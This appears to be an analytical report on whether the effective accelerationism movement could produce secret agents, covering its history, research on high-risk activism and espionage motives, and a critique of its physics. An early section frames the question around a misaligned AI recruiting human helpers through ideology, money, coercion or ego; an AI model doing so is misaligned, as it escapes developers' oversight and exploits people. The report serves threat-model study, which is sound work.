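# Effective accelerationism as a possible source of covert agents

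## The question and the movement in brief

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its adherents want companies to develop technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), as fast as possible and with little regulation. They think unhindered progress will solve longstanding problems such as poverty and war. Their insults for people who disagree include "doomer", for someone who fears advanced AI, and "decel", for someone who wants to slow it down. Nearly all of their activity is public, including posting, joking, starting companies and arguing with people who want to regulate technology.

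The question is whether effective accelerationism could produce people who work secretly for its aims and accept prison or disgrace for doing so, as some communists did for the Soviet Union. The question is worth asking even if the movement has not yet produced such people.

### Why anyone asks

The worry comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems doing what people intend. An AI that came to pursue aims its developers never gave it would need people for some purposes, because however clever it was, it could not hold a security clearance, attend a meeting as an employee or physically enter a secure building. Some of those people might be deceived and never learn whom they were helping. Others might know and help because they thought it was right.

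Intelligence agencies commonly sort their sources' motives for betraying an employer or a country into four categories, known by the acronym MICE: money, ideology, coercion and ego. Money includes both greed and debt. Ideology means belief in the cause. Coercion includes blackmail and threats, and ego includes vanity, resentment and the wish to matter. The scheme is a training aid more than a theory, because sources often have several of these motives at once. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, was in debt and also had a low opinion of the agency.

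An AI could recruit people through money, coercion or ego without any movement, because people everywhere have debts, secrets and grievances. Recruiting through ideology requires an existing body of belief, and e/acc could supply one. If it has already persuaded some thousands of technically able people that machine intelligence may deserve to inherit the future, an AI that wanted helpers would have less persuading to do.

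In this report, covert service means secret work, done under someone else's direction or for their benefit, that would bring prison or disgrace if discovered. That other party, called the principal, may be a person, an organisation, a state or, in the case that prompts the question, an AI. The definition excludes much that is merely private. An engineer who posts e/acc slogans under a false name, for example, serves nobody by keeping the secret and risks little more than embarrassment.

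Covert service can be a single act or sustained work, and the two make very different demands. A single act is risky but brief, and people often do it on their own initiative. In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, mailed one classified report on Russian election interference to a news site. She needed access and a few days' resolve. She had no handler and no plan for a second delivery, and was sentenced to five years and three months in prison. Sustained service is secret work under direction for months or years. Kim Philby agreed to work for Soviet intelligence in 1934, joined the British secret service in 1940 and did not flee to Moscow until 1963. He needed Soviet officers to report to, the discipline to deceive friends and colleagues for decades, and a belief in communism strong enough to survive Stalin's pact with Hitler.

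### From a newsletter to a slogan

The earliest known trace of e/acc is a May 2022 newsletter by four writers using their Twitter names (@BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle). "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos, announced the movement on Twitter the same month as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos has since admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or provocative post. Several readers asked what e/acc was. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent industry critic, called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers".

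A fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, followed in July 2022 on Jezos's own newsletter. It derives the programme from physics, arguing that the universe favours whatever captures and uses the most energy, and it disclaims any particular allegiance to biological life. By its own description, it is a hasty set of point-form notes. It credits "the original post" to another pseudonym, Swarthy, so the authorship of the founding texts is somewhat unclear.

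The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction, whereas e/acc calls for developing it faster. When speaking seriously, the founders were less reckless than this suggests. The New Atlantis reports that Jezos and Bayeslord both said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, as long as fear does not set the pace of development.

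For most of a year the movement was a small group of people who knew one another online. Then ChatGPT brought AI to public attention, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause development of anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". Technologists who found all this timid, many of whom did not work on AI, already had a movement they could join. Bayeslord and Jezos, still anonymous, were by then arguing their case on podcasts, as in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry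 Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their public profiles.

The movement's limited fame dates from the rest of 2023. In October Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that several newspapers read as e/acc doctrine. In November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, dates the phrase's entry into the mainstream to that dispute. In December *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked at Google. E/acc still called itself leaderless, as Studio Dirt noted that winter. People could join or leave simply by adding "e/acc" to a profile or deleting it.

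People disagree about when the movement peaked and whether it is now over. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a personal essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, puts the last peak in the summer of 2024, when start-up founders, far-right attention-seekers and well-known venture capitalists were all repeating the same ideas. It judges the movement "for the most part, dead", and argues that it declined because believing in AI no longer set people apart once everyone agreed that AI mattered. A commenter replied that e/acc might have faded because it got what it asked for, a technology sector free to build.

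Mathur (2026) takes the opposite view in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece for the student newspaper of Imperial College London, which says e/acc was "propelled" to the front of the AI debate in August and September 2026. Mathur cites calls for rapid AI growth from President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and a declaration by an account linked to the Department of War that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". That week Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, and Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was targeting effective altruists. But an official can detest effective altruism without having heard of e/acc, and a chipmaker has other reasons to want more AI. Mathur also calls Andreessen a co-founder of e/acc, which accounts from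 2022 and 2023 do not support.

Verdon is still publicly active. *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), from Andreessen's venture capital firm a16z, presents his April debate with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin defends a rival programme, d/acc, which a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarises as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. A long interview with Verdon for a documentary film followed in July, and Hsu also released it as a podcast, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. The most likely reading is that the policy has prospered while people's identification with the movement has weakened. That identification matters more to whether the movement could produce covert agents, because a person who merely agrees with a policy has little reason to go to prison for it.

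### Three things called accelerationism

The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc, and a search for it will turn up some alarming people who have no part in the movement. Benjamin Noys, a critic of the idea, popularised the word in 2010 as a name for thinkers who hoped to get beyond capitalism by driving its own forces harder. The best-known accelerationist is Nick Land, a philosopher who led a small collective at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land described capitalism as an autonomous force heading for a technological singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control, and expected AI to surpass and eliminate humanity. Left-wing writers later developed a version in which automation would free people from work. In November 2025 Noys wrote in e-flux (2025) about accelerationism's failure to persist into the present.

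E/acc descends from Land, whom its founding notes credit with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Breland's magazine article on the movement, *merchants of death*, observes that its current proponents keep their distance from Land, a philosopher with far-right views. The relevant difference here is over what people should do. Mark Fisher, who belonged to the Warwick group, described its outlook as a celebration of the irrelevance of human agency, and on that view a secret helper would be pointless. The e/acc notes, by contrast, make it a goal to help the process along. Vincent Lê's essay *The no-human future* (2026) makes a similar distinction in arguing that terrorists and "tech bros" both treat accelerationism as a weapon, whereas Land had glimpsed something darker.

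Militant accelerationists are neo-Nazi and other white supremacist terrorists who believe modern society is past saving and try to hasten its collapse through murder and sabotage, so that white ethnostates can replace it. Their ideas go back to American neo-Nazis of the 1970s, who developed them independently of Land. They seem to have picked up the word "accelerationism" in the 2010s, when Land's later anti-democratic writing circulated close to the online far right. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to accelerationist tactics. The movement is still active. *From Active Clubs to 'Acceleration Clubs'* (November 2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes neo-Nazi accelerationists adapting the "active club", a kind of far-right fitness and fighting group.

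Militant accelerationism shares the word "accelerationism" and a little ancestry with e/acc. Its followers promote attacks on the power grid, whereas e/acc's supporters want civilisation to use as much energy as it can get. The many arrests of "accelerationists" in the news are of neo-Nazis and are no evidence about what Verdon's readers might do.

### The argument in five premises

For e/acc to produce covert agents out of conviction, something like the following would have to hold.

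1. The doctrine gives members a reason to sacrifice themselves, and not only a reason to found companies and win arguments.
2. There is a principal they could serve.
3. Some members are both committed and usefully placed, with access to something a principal would want.
4. The movement's joking style does not prevent serious commitment.
5. Secret action would offer them something that open action does not.

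Sustained service needs all five together in one person for years. Without a reason for sacrifice, the agent will stop when the work becomes frightening or dull. Without a principal, there is nobody to direct the work or use it. The agent must combine commitment with access, since an enthusiast may lack access and an ordinary employee may lack commitment. A believer who can always treat the cause as a joke has a way out that Philby lacked. And if the cause is advancing well enough in the open, a double life adds risk and strain without helping it.

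A single act requires much less. It doesn't need a principal, and Winner's had none. It probably doesn't depend on the premise about joking either, since people sometimes do reckless things half as a dare and find out afterwards how serious they were. The doctrine doesn't have to justify a ruined life, because someone who acts once may expect not to be caught. The act still requires access, some advantage in secrecy (nobody leaks what they could lawfully publish), and enough conviction to carry it out.

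Neither form requires the typical adherent to be a likely agent. If each of *N* adherents had the same small and independent probability *p* of becoming an agent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With illustrative values of one in ten thousand for *p* and five thousand for *N*, that chance is about 39 per cent. So a movement can be almost entirely harmless and still be worth examining. But the formula assumes that each adherent's chance is independent, and several of the premises describe conditions that all adherents share. If no principal exists, *p* for sustained service is zero for every adherent, however large the movement, while the chance of a single act is unchanged.

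## What makes people accept prison or disgrace for a cause

Far more people agree with a cause than will suffer for it, so the number who share a movement's opinions is a poor guide to the number who would risk prison for it. Sociologists and psychologists have spent decades studying what separates the two groups. They studied protesters, churches, communes and fighters, because hardly any of them could study secret agents at work. Some of what they learned applies only loosely to someone who, like Philby, must pretend for years to believe the opposite of what he believes.

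### Who went to Mississippi

The most useful evidence comes from Freedom Summer, a 1964 project in which civil rights organisations asked university students, most of them white and from the North, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering Black voters and teaching in temporary schools. This was high-risk activism, meaning political action that exposes a person to serious legal, physical or social harm. Volunteers had to support themselves and find their own bail money. On 21 June, while many were still training in Ohio, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three project workers, James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner.

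In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam used the long forms that applicants had filled in beforehand to compare 720 who went to Mississippi with 241 who did not turn up, a quarter of the total. The forms recorded why each applicant wanted to go, which organisations they belonged to and what civil rights work they had already done. They also asked for the names of at least ten people who should hear about the applicant's summer. The organisers wanted these names for publicity, but McAdam could use them to see roughly who knew whom.

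The applicants who went differed from the no-shows in three main ways: they belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. They were better placed to act on their convictions, which barely differed from those of the no-shows. McAdam wrote in his later book on the project that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed to Freedom Summer than the no-shows", a passage reproduced in *Activism and social linkages* by the blogger Milan.

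McAdam's comparison does not show that belief is unimportant, because everyone in it believed strongly enough to offer to spend a dangerous summer in Mississippi at their own expense. Similarly, height has much more to do with who becomes a professional basketball player than with which good professionals become very good ones. Belief plays a similar role in McAdam's own model, in which an intense identification with a movement's values disposes people to act, and earlier activism and supportive friends then pull them in.

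The effect of belief is easier to see when researchers start from a wider population. In *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why* (2006), Michael Biggs reanalysed a survey of Black students in the South to learn who had joined the sit-ins of 1960, when students occupied seats at segregated lunch counters. Strong grievances and the hope of success both made students more likely to join.

Friendship is a less straightforward cause than it looks. In *Beyond Structural Analysis* (2001), McAdam criticised his own field for surveying people who had already become activists and finding that they knew other activists, since plenty of people who stayed at home may have known activists too. The Freedom Summer study partly avoids this problem because it includes the no-shows, but it leaves open how a friend makes the difference. McAdam's answer, developed with Ronnelle Paulsen in 1993, is that four things have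 to happen: someone asks the person to take part, the person connects the movement with an identity they already value, the people who sustain that identity approve, and nobody else who matters to them objects strongly. On this account, a friend in the movement may have no effect, and a parent's disapproval can outweigh the influence of several friends.

The ties that bring people into a movement may also have changed since the 1960s. *Black Networks Matter*, a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, found that Black people mobilised one another through social media, and spurred friends who were not Black to protest by sharing their own encounters with racism. Earlier research had stressed strong ties inside the movement and within one race. The finding is relevant to a movement as online as effective accelerationism. But joining a march with thousands of other people requires much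 less commitment than spending a summer in Mississippi did, and the study does not show whether online acquaintances would keep anyone committed through years of danger.

McAdam's follow-up of the 1964 volunteers in the 1980s is the most relevant evidence on sustained service. Those who were still politically active had stronger organisational affiliations than the rest and had kept their ties to other activists. They had gone on living among people who expected activism of them. A secret agent usually has to give up or hide such company, and must find something else to take its place.

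### What a sacrifice shows

Earlier activism set the Mississippi volunteers apart almost as much as friendship did, and a theory from the economics of religion may help explain why. A costly commitment is a sacrifice that shows sincerity because someone who did not believe would be unlikely to make it. Suppose belonging to a group is worth *b* to a true believer and a smaller amount, *f*, to a free rider, who wants the company and the help but does not mean to contribute. If the group imposes a rule that places a burden *c* on each member, and *f* < *c* < *b*, the believer stays and the free rider leaves. The rule need not be useful in itself, so a strange form of dress or a ban on coffee can work if the burden is large enough.

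The economist Laurence Iannaccone applied this reasoning to American denominations in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). Strict rules, he argued, screen out half-hearted members, who would otherwise lower everyone's enthusiasm. They also make life outside the group harder to enjoy, so those who remain put more of their time into the group. Members of strict churches did attend more often than members of lenient ones, and gave more money although they earned less. Iannaccone thought strictness helps only up to a point, since a church can ask so much that even believers leave.

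Communes offer a harder test, because a commune soon collapses if its members stop contributing. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) gathered records of the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on members. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices lasted longer, but the number of sacrifices made no such difference among secular communes.

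The screening theory alone does not explain that contrast, since a ban on alcohol should deter a free rider in a socialist commune as well as in a Christian one. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge had suggested that the rewards differ. Members of a religious commune expect their reward after death, where nobody can check whether it arrives, whereas members of a secular commune expect a better life now and can see whether they are getting one. A secular group that asks for sacrifice therefore has to keep justifying it. This suggests that effective accelerationism could not make its members devoted merely by demanding sacrifices. It would also have to promise a reward whose arrival members could not check, and one in a sufficiently distant future might meet that condition.

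The evidence from communes is weaker than this suggests. Many earlier researchers found that religious communes outlived secular ones. In one historical sample of 143 communes, 63 per cent of the religious ones lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones. But most of those researchers had not allowed for other differences between communes. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, did so for 454 modern communes. They found that size, age and ownership of the land mattered to which communes survived from 1995 to 2000, but that religion had no significant direct effect. They also recorded whether communes charged a fee to join and whether members shared their income, perhaps the closest modern equivalents of the old sacrifices, and they list neither among the significant factors. However, five years is a short period, and their directory left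 out traditional monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, a strict Anabaptist group, where costly rules would be most expected to work.

A person who has already made sacrifices for a cause may be more willing to make another because the earlier ones cost them friends and prospects outside it, and they do not want to think the loss was for nothing. Or they may have been unusually devoted from the start, and the earlier sacrifices only revealed it. Past sacrifice is a clue to who might take a serious risk under either explanation. But demanding more sacrifice would make a movement more dangerous only if sacrifice changes people.

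### Fusion with a group and values beyond price

Psychologists have tried to measure devotion more directly. William Swann and his colleagues study identity fusion, in which people feel so at one with a group that they feel a threat to it as a threat to themselves. Their simplest measure is a set of pictures in which a small circle representing the self overlaps to varying degrees with a large circle representing the group. People who choose the picture with the small circle wholly inside the large one count as fused. Fusion differs from ordinary group loyalty in that fused people still feel strongly that they are individuals and regard what they do for the group as their own doing.

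In *Dying and Killing for One's Group* (2010), Swann and colleagues asked Spaniards to imagine a runaway trolley about to kill five other Spaniards, whom they could save by jumping to their own deaths in front of it. Most of those who were fused with Spain said they would jump, and most of the others said they would not. In a second experiment, fused participants were also ready to die for other Europeans, but not for Americans.

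The obvious objection is that nobody actually jumped. People risk nothing by saying they would die for Spain, and those who have just declared themselves one with Spain may feel they have to say so to be consistent. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues partly met this objection in *Brothers in Arms* (2014), a survey of 179 members of Libyan battalions that had fought Muammar Gaddafi's forces in 2011. Front-line fighters were more likely than men in support roles to say that their bond with their battalion was stronger than their bond with their family. The front-line fighters had taken real risks, but the researchers questioned them after the danger had begun, so fusion may well be both a cause and a result of fighting side by side.

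The anthropologist Scott Atran puts more weight on what people believe than on whom they feel close to. Atran studies sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits, as most parents would refuse to sell a child. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Atran, Jeremy Ginges and other colleagues showed Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something important to them, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some deals also included a material benefit. Among participants who treated the issue as sacred, the benefit increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession from the other side, such as a recognition of its own wrongs, reduced both.

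Here too the evidence consists of answers to questions, and people have reasons to exaggerate how firm they are. A negotiator, for example, gains by saying that something is not for sale. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner, 2000) found that people who said they would never trade a value often gave way when the harm to it was small or unlikely, or when the researchers asked them to think of exceptions. Some values that people call sacred are therefore opinions that have not yet been tested. This makes it particularly hard to judge how committed effective accelerationists are, because they are fond of sweeping declarations.

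Atran expects the greatest sacrifices from people who share a sacred value with a group they are fused with. Such people do not have to believe that the sacrifice will succeed. This matters for covert service because an agent whose willingness depends on the odds has a reason to stop whenever the odds get worse.

### Why Americans have spied

Records of actual spies provide a check on these questionnaire answers. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office, keeps a database of Americans who have committed espionage or related offences. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 of them, grouped by when they began. The table gives each person's sole motive or, where there were several, the one the researchers judged primary.

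| Sole or primary motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Money is the most common motive in every period, although since 1990 it has led by only one case. In a separate count for the earlier decades, Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, similarly found that money was the primary motive in 55.4 per cent of cases. In the table, Herbig includes ideology under divided loyalties, which means putting a commitment to another country or cause before the United States. This was the main motive for 52 of the 209. They include communists, but also supporters of terrorist organisations and people who wanted to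 help a country where they had been born or had family.

Attachment to a country seems to account for much of people's willingness to accept prison or disgrace for a cause. In Herbig's figures, divided loyalties were a motive, strong or weak, for 34 of the 50 naturalised citizens in the database (68 per cent), but for only 31 of the 159 people born in the United States (about 19 per cent). Some of those 31 also had a particular country in mind. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer who passed documents to Israel, was born in Connecticut but had grown up in British Palestine. An earlier PERSEREC study by Herbig reported a rise in divided loyalty since 1990, and according to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, its figures concerned patriotic attachment to a foreign country rather than ideology. Effective accelerationism has no homeland or diaspora, so the only precedents for it among people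 with divided loyalties are the smaller number who acted from ideology.

That part does include some formidable agents. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department official, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades and took no money. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the court that she had "felt morally obligated" to help Cuba defend itself against American policy. Montes spent more than twenty years in prison, and Kendall Myers received a life sentence. Neither had family ties to Cuba, but both had decided that it was in the right.

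Herbig's cases also complicate McAdam's finding about friends. Of the Americans who began spying after 1990, 60 per cent volunteered, and family or friends recruited only 40 per cent of the rest, or roughly one in six of the total. But once they had begun, some spies came to depend heavily on the officers they reported to. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, complained in a letter to his handlers of "a long and lonely time". If ideological agents need company as much as activists do, the principal may have to provide it.

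The counts have several weaknesses. Herbig calls any ranking of a person's motives subjective and inexact, and for some of the 209 the only evidence is what they said afterwards, when they had good reason to present themselves as idealists. The database leaves out spies who were never caught. Its most recent group includes leaks, breaches of export controls and thefts of trade secrets as well as classic espionage, which accounts for some of the apparent change since 1990. The database also begins in 1947, just after the peak of ideological spying in American history. War on the Rocks' *The Big Breach* notes that hundreds of Americans spied for the Soviet Union between the 1930s and 1945 because they thought communism offered humanity a brighter future, and that ideological spies have been rare since the late 1970s. So the share of spies who act from belief was high when a great many educated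 people believed that one foreign state embodied the future, and it fell when they stopped believing it.

### The Cambridge benchmark

Britain's best-known spies, Kim Philby, Donald Maclean, Guy Burgess, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross, remain the standard for sustained service. All five studied at Cambridge and began working for Soviet intelligence in the 1930s. Unemployment had persuaded them that capitalism was failing, Hitler had taken power in Germany, and the Soviet Union looked to them like the only state prepared to fight fascism. Friendship also helped to draw them in, as Philby suggested Maclean and Burgess to his Soviet contact, and Burgess later helped to recruit Blunt. They gave up open communism, so old comrades took them for careerists or turncoats, and Philby even posed as a friend of Nazi Germany. Between them they served in the Foreign Office, both main intelligence services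 and the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, and they passed thousands of documents to Moscow. They did it mostly without pay, and they carried on even during the war, when some Soviet officers suspected that the group was a British deception. None of the five went to prison. Burgess, Maclean and Philby ended their lives in the Soviet Union, and Blunt, who became a distinguished art historian, lost his knighthood when Margaret Thatcher named him in Parliament in 1979.

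### Five conditions

The five earlier premises concern the movement as a whole. The conditions below specify what it would mean for an individual member to be committed enough to serve in secret. The evidence is much better for some conditions than for others.

1. The person holds some value as non-negotiable. The evidence is moderate. Atran and his colleagues have found the same pattern on both sides of a bitter conflict, and Montes and the Myerses show that some people will spy for years without payment. But most of the experiments measure what people say, and Baron and Leshner showed that many such declarations weaken under questioning.

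2. The person has close ties to other committed people. For public activism this has the strongest support of the five, because McAdam could compare people who went with people who had meant to go, and many other researchers have found similar patterns. For covert service the support is weaker. The Cambridge spies were friends and the Myerses were married, but most recent American spies volunteered.

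3. The person has already paid costs for the cause. The evidence is mixed. Earlier activism distinguished the Mississippi volunteers, and costly rules went with survival in the religious communes of the nineteenth century, though not in the secular ones. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of paying a cost from the devotion that led the person to pay it.

4. The person feels that something they value is under urgent threat. Support for this is suggestive at best. Biggs found that strong grievances mattered in the sit-ins, but a grievance can be old and an urgent threat cannot. Most of the remaining evidence is historical, such as the effect of Hitler's rise on students in the 1930s, and in hindsight almost any period can look urgent to the people who acted in it.

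5. The person sees no adequate lawful route to the same end. This has the weakest support. It fits Mississippi in 1964, where officials kept nearly all Black citizens from voting. It fits Montes only if one accepts her own view of the matter, since she lived in a democracy and could have resigned and campaigned against the embargo on Cuba. What counts is whether the person thinks lawful action would be enough, and no researcher has measured that in advance among people who went on to spy.

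Nobody has tested whether these five conditions predict who will take serious risks. That would require measuring all five in a large group of believers and then waiting to see who acted. The conditions come largely from studies of people who did act, and the Cambridge spies fit them well partly because cases like theirs suggested the conditions. Many people who meet all five will never break a law, and Ames, who spied for money, met none. The conditions are also less relevant to single acts such as Reality Winner's, which needed neither committed friends nor earlier sacrifices.

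## What the doctrine says and what it asks of a believer

Ana Montes believed she had a duty to help Cuba. Effective accelerationism could produce someone like her only if its doctrine gave members a comparable reason for sacrifice, which is the first of the five premises. The best place to look for such a reason is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the July 2022 statement in which Beff Jezos tried to derive the movement's programme from physics.

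### From heat to capitalism

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with the origin of life. Jezos attributes it to "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter rearranges itself to draw free energy from its surroundings, and so preserves and copies its own pattern. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, like that in sunlight or petrol. Using it up turns it into waste heat and raises entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside. Jezos concludes from England's work that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy and turning it into entropy.

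The rest of the doctrine applies this principle at increasingly large scales. Living things copy themselves because more copies use up more free energy. The principle operates over generations as evolution and within a lifetime as intelligence, since an animal that recognises patterns finds food sooner. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources inside the larger organism of civilisation. Capitalism directs resources to the companies and states that are useful to civilisation, so Jezos counts it as a form of intelligence too.

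The politics follows from the claim that nobody can steer such a system from above. It holds that officials see only part of what is happening and rely on models simple enough for people to understand, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy harms everything below it. Jezos adds a mathematical argument based on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, by the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. According to the theorem, a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. Jezos infers that regulation slows progress by making things more alike.

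In a simple version of the theorem, a population contains several types, and type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of it and grows at a fixed rate *rᵢ*. If the average growth rate is *r̄*, each type's share changes at the rate *pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*). The average therefore rises at the rate Σ*pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)², which is the variance of the growth rates. If half of all firms grow by 2 per cent a year and half by 4 per cent, the average is 3 per cent and at first rises by 0.01 percentage points a year. If the two rates are 0 and 6 per cent, the average is still 3 per cent but at first rises nine times as fast.

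This is a fair argument for letting people try different things, but a weak one against regulation. The derivation assumes that one type's growth does not affect another's, but regulators usually step in because it does, as when a factory poisons its neighbours' water. Fitness here also means only growth, so a fraud that spreads quickly counts as very fit. Some rules also protect variety, such as competition law, which exists partly to stop one firm from taking over the rest.

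The notes end with a call to follow the "will of the universe" by embracing its supposed bias towards larger and smarter civilisations, whether or not their members are biological. Jezos describes this as having "faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

### What England proved

The physics is respectable. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, started from the fact that one bacterium readily becomes two, whereas nobody has ever seen one of a pair turn back into the food it grew from. The laws of motion allow the reverse process but make it fantastically improbable. England showed that this imbalance sets a minimum on the entropy that the forward process must produce:

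β⟨*Q*⟩ + Δ*S* + ln[π(II→I) / π(I→II)] ≥ 0

The symbols have the following meanings.

- I and II are two conditions that an observer can tell apart, such as "one bacterium in the dish" and "two bacteria in the dish".
- π(I→II) is the probability that a system prepared in condition I is in condition II after a set time.
- π(II→I) is the probability that it is back in condition I after the same length of time again.
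- ⟨*Q*⟩ is the average heat that the system gives off to its surroundings on the way from I to II.
- β is 1 divided by the temperature of the surroundings, in units that make Boltzmann's constant equal to 1, so β⟨*Q*⟩ is the entropy the surroundings gain.
- Δ*S* is the change in the system's own entropy.

The first two terms add up to the total entropy produced, so the inequality requires that total to be at least the logarithm of how many times likelier the forward change is than the reverse. If the forward change is a thousand times likelier, the total must be at least ln 1000, or about 6.9. If I and II each include every possible state, both probabilities are 1, the logarithm is zero, and the inequality becomes the ordinary second law of thermodynamics. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives the same relation from deterministic instead of random motion and concludes that it is based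 on "serious physical ideas".

England then applied the result to things that copy themselves. Let *g* be the rate at which each copy makes another, and δ the rate at which a copy falls apart into the ingredients it came from. Making one copy must then produce total entropy of at least ln(*g*/δ). For a given δ, a replicator that gives off more heat can in principle grow faster. This part of England's paper comes closest to Jezos's reading. England's example is an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years. It must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the measured figure is about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that the same reaction would have to release 16, which is more than it has available, so DNA could not copy itself this way at that speed.

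But the inequality only sets a minimum for the heat a process must give off. It does not imply that processes which give off a lot of heat are likely to happen or to build anything. A bonfire, for example, gives off plenty of heat and leaves ash. England also noted that a replicator can reduce the heat it must give off by being simpler or by wearing out sooner, which does not suggest a tendency towards greater civilisations.

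Even the application to replicators is now in doubt. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but argues that nothing can both multiply and turn back into its ingredients at fixed rates per copy. If it did, the minimum entropy per copy would grow without limit as the population grew. Real organisms instead decay into waste through a separate process, whose speed has no general connection with the heat of reproduction. When Kolchinsky put the actual death rate of *E. coli* bacteria into the formula, it gave a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division, whereas England estimates that a division produces about 330 billion.

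### Where "exponentially favors" comes from

The claim about favoured futures comes from a later paper, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*. They consider matter that some outside force keeps driving, as sunlight drives chemistry on the Earth's surface, and ask which of two possible outcomes, II or III, is likelier from the same starting point. Their answer, in slightly simplified notation, is

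ln[*P*(II) / *P*(III)] = Δln Ω + Δln *R* + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as that outcome, so disorder helps. *R* is the probability of running back to the start, and it is high when few barriers stand in the way. Ψ is the average heat given off on the way to the outcome, measured as entropy, and Φ is a correction for how much that heat varies from one route to another.

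Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, differences on the right have exponential effects. If two outcomes are otherwise alike but the route to one gives off 5 more units of heat, that outcome is *e*⁵, or about 148, times as likely. Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle that sits between two equal barriers and is equally likely to hop left or right. If an outside force makes the left-hand barrier and the state behind it rise and fall together, the particle hops left more often, and only the leftward hops give off heat.

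So Jezos did not invent the exponential, and his reading is close to what some physicists have written. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019), a review article, also concludes that systems are more likely to follow paths that dissipate more. The notes leave out the condition that the outcomes be alike in every other respect, which they seldom are. Perunov and colleagues say that disorder and the ease of reaching nearby states often outweigh dissipation. The heat in their equation is only the heat given off while a structure forms, and they do not predict that the structure will then consume as much energy as it can. Twelve years later physicists still call the idea a hypothesis, as in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026).

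### Whether the universe wants greater minds

The most detailed reply to Jezos's physics is *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong that accepts England's mathematics but rejects the conclusions the movement draws from it. Its simplest example is a tree and the soil around its roots, sealed off so that only light and heat can pass in or out. The tree turns sunlight into waste heat, but bare soil would do the same, so dissipation gives little reason to expect a tree rather than bare soil. A dark forest does absorb more light than pale sand, but so does a car park. The essay also points out that lifeless Mercury, which is smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, absorbs and emits roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth does.

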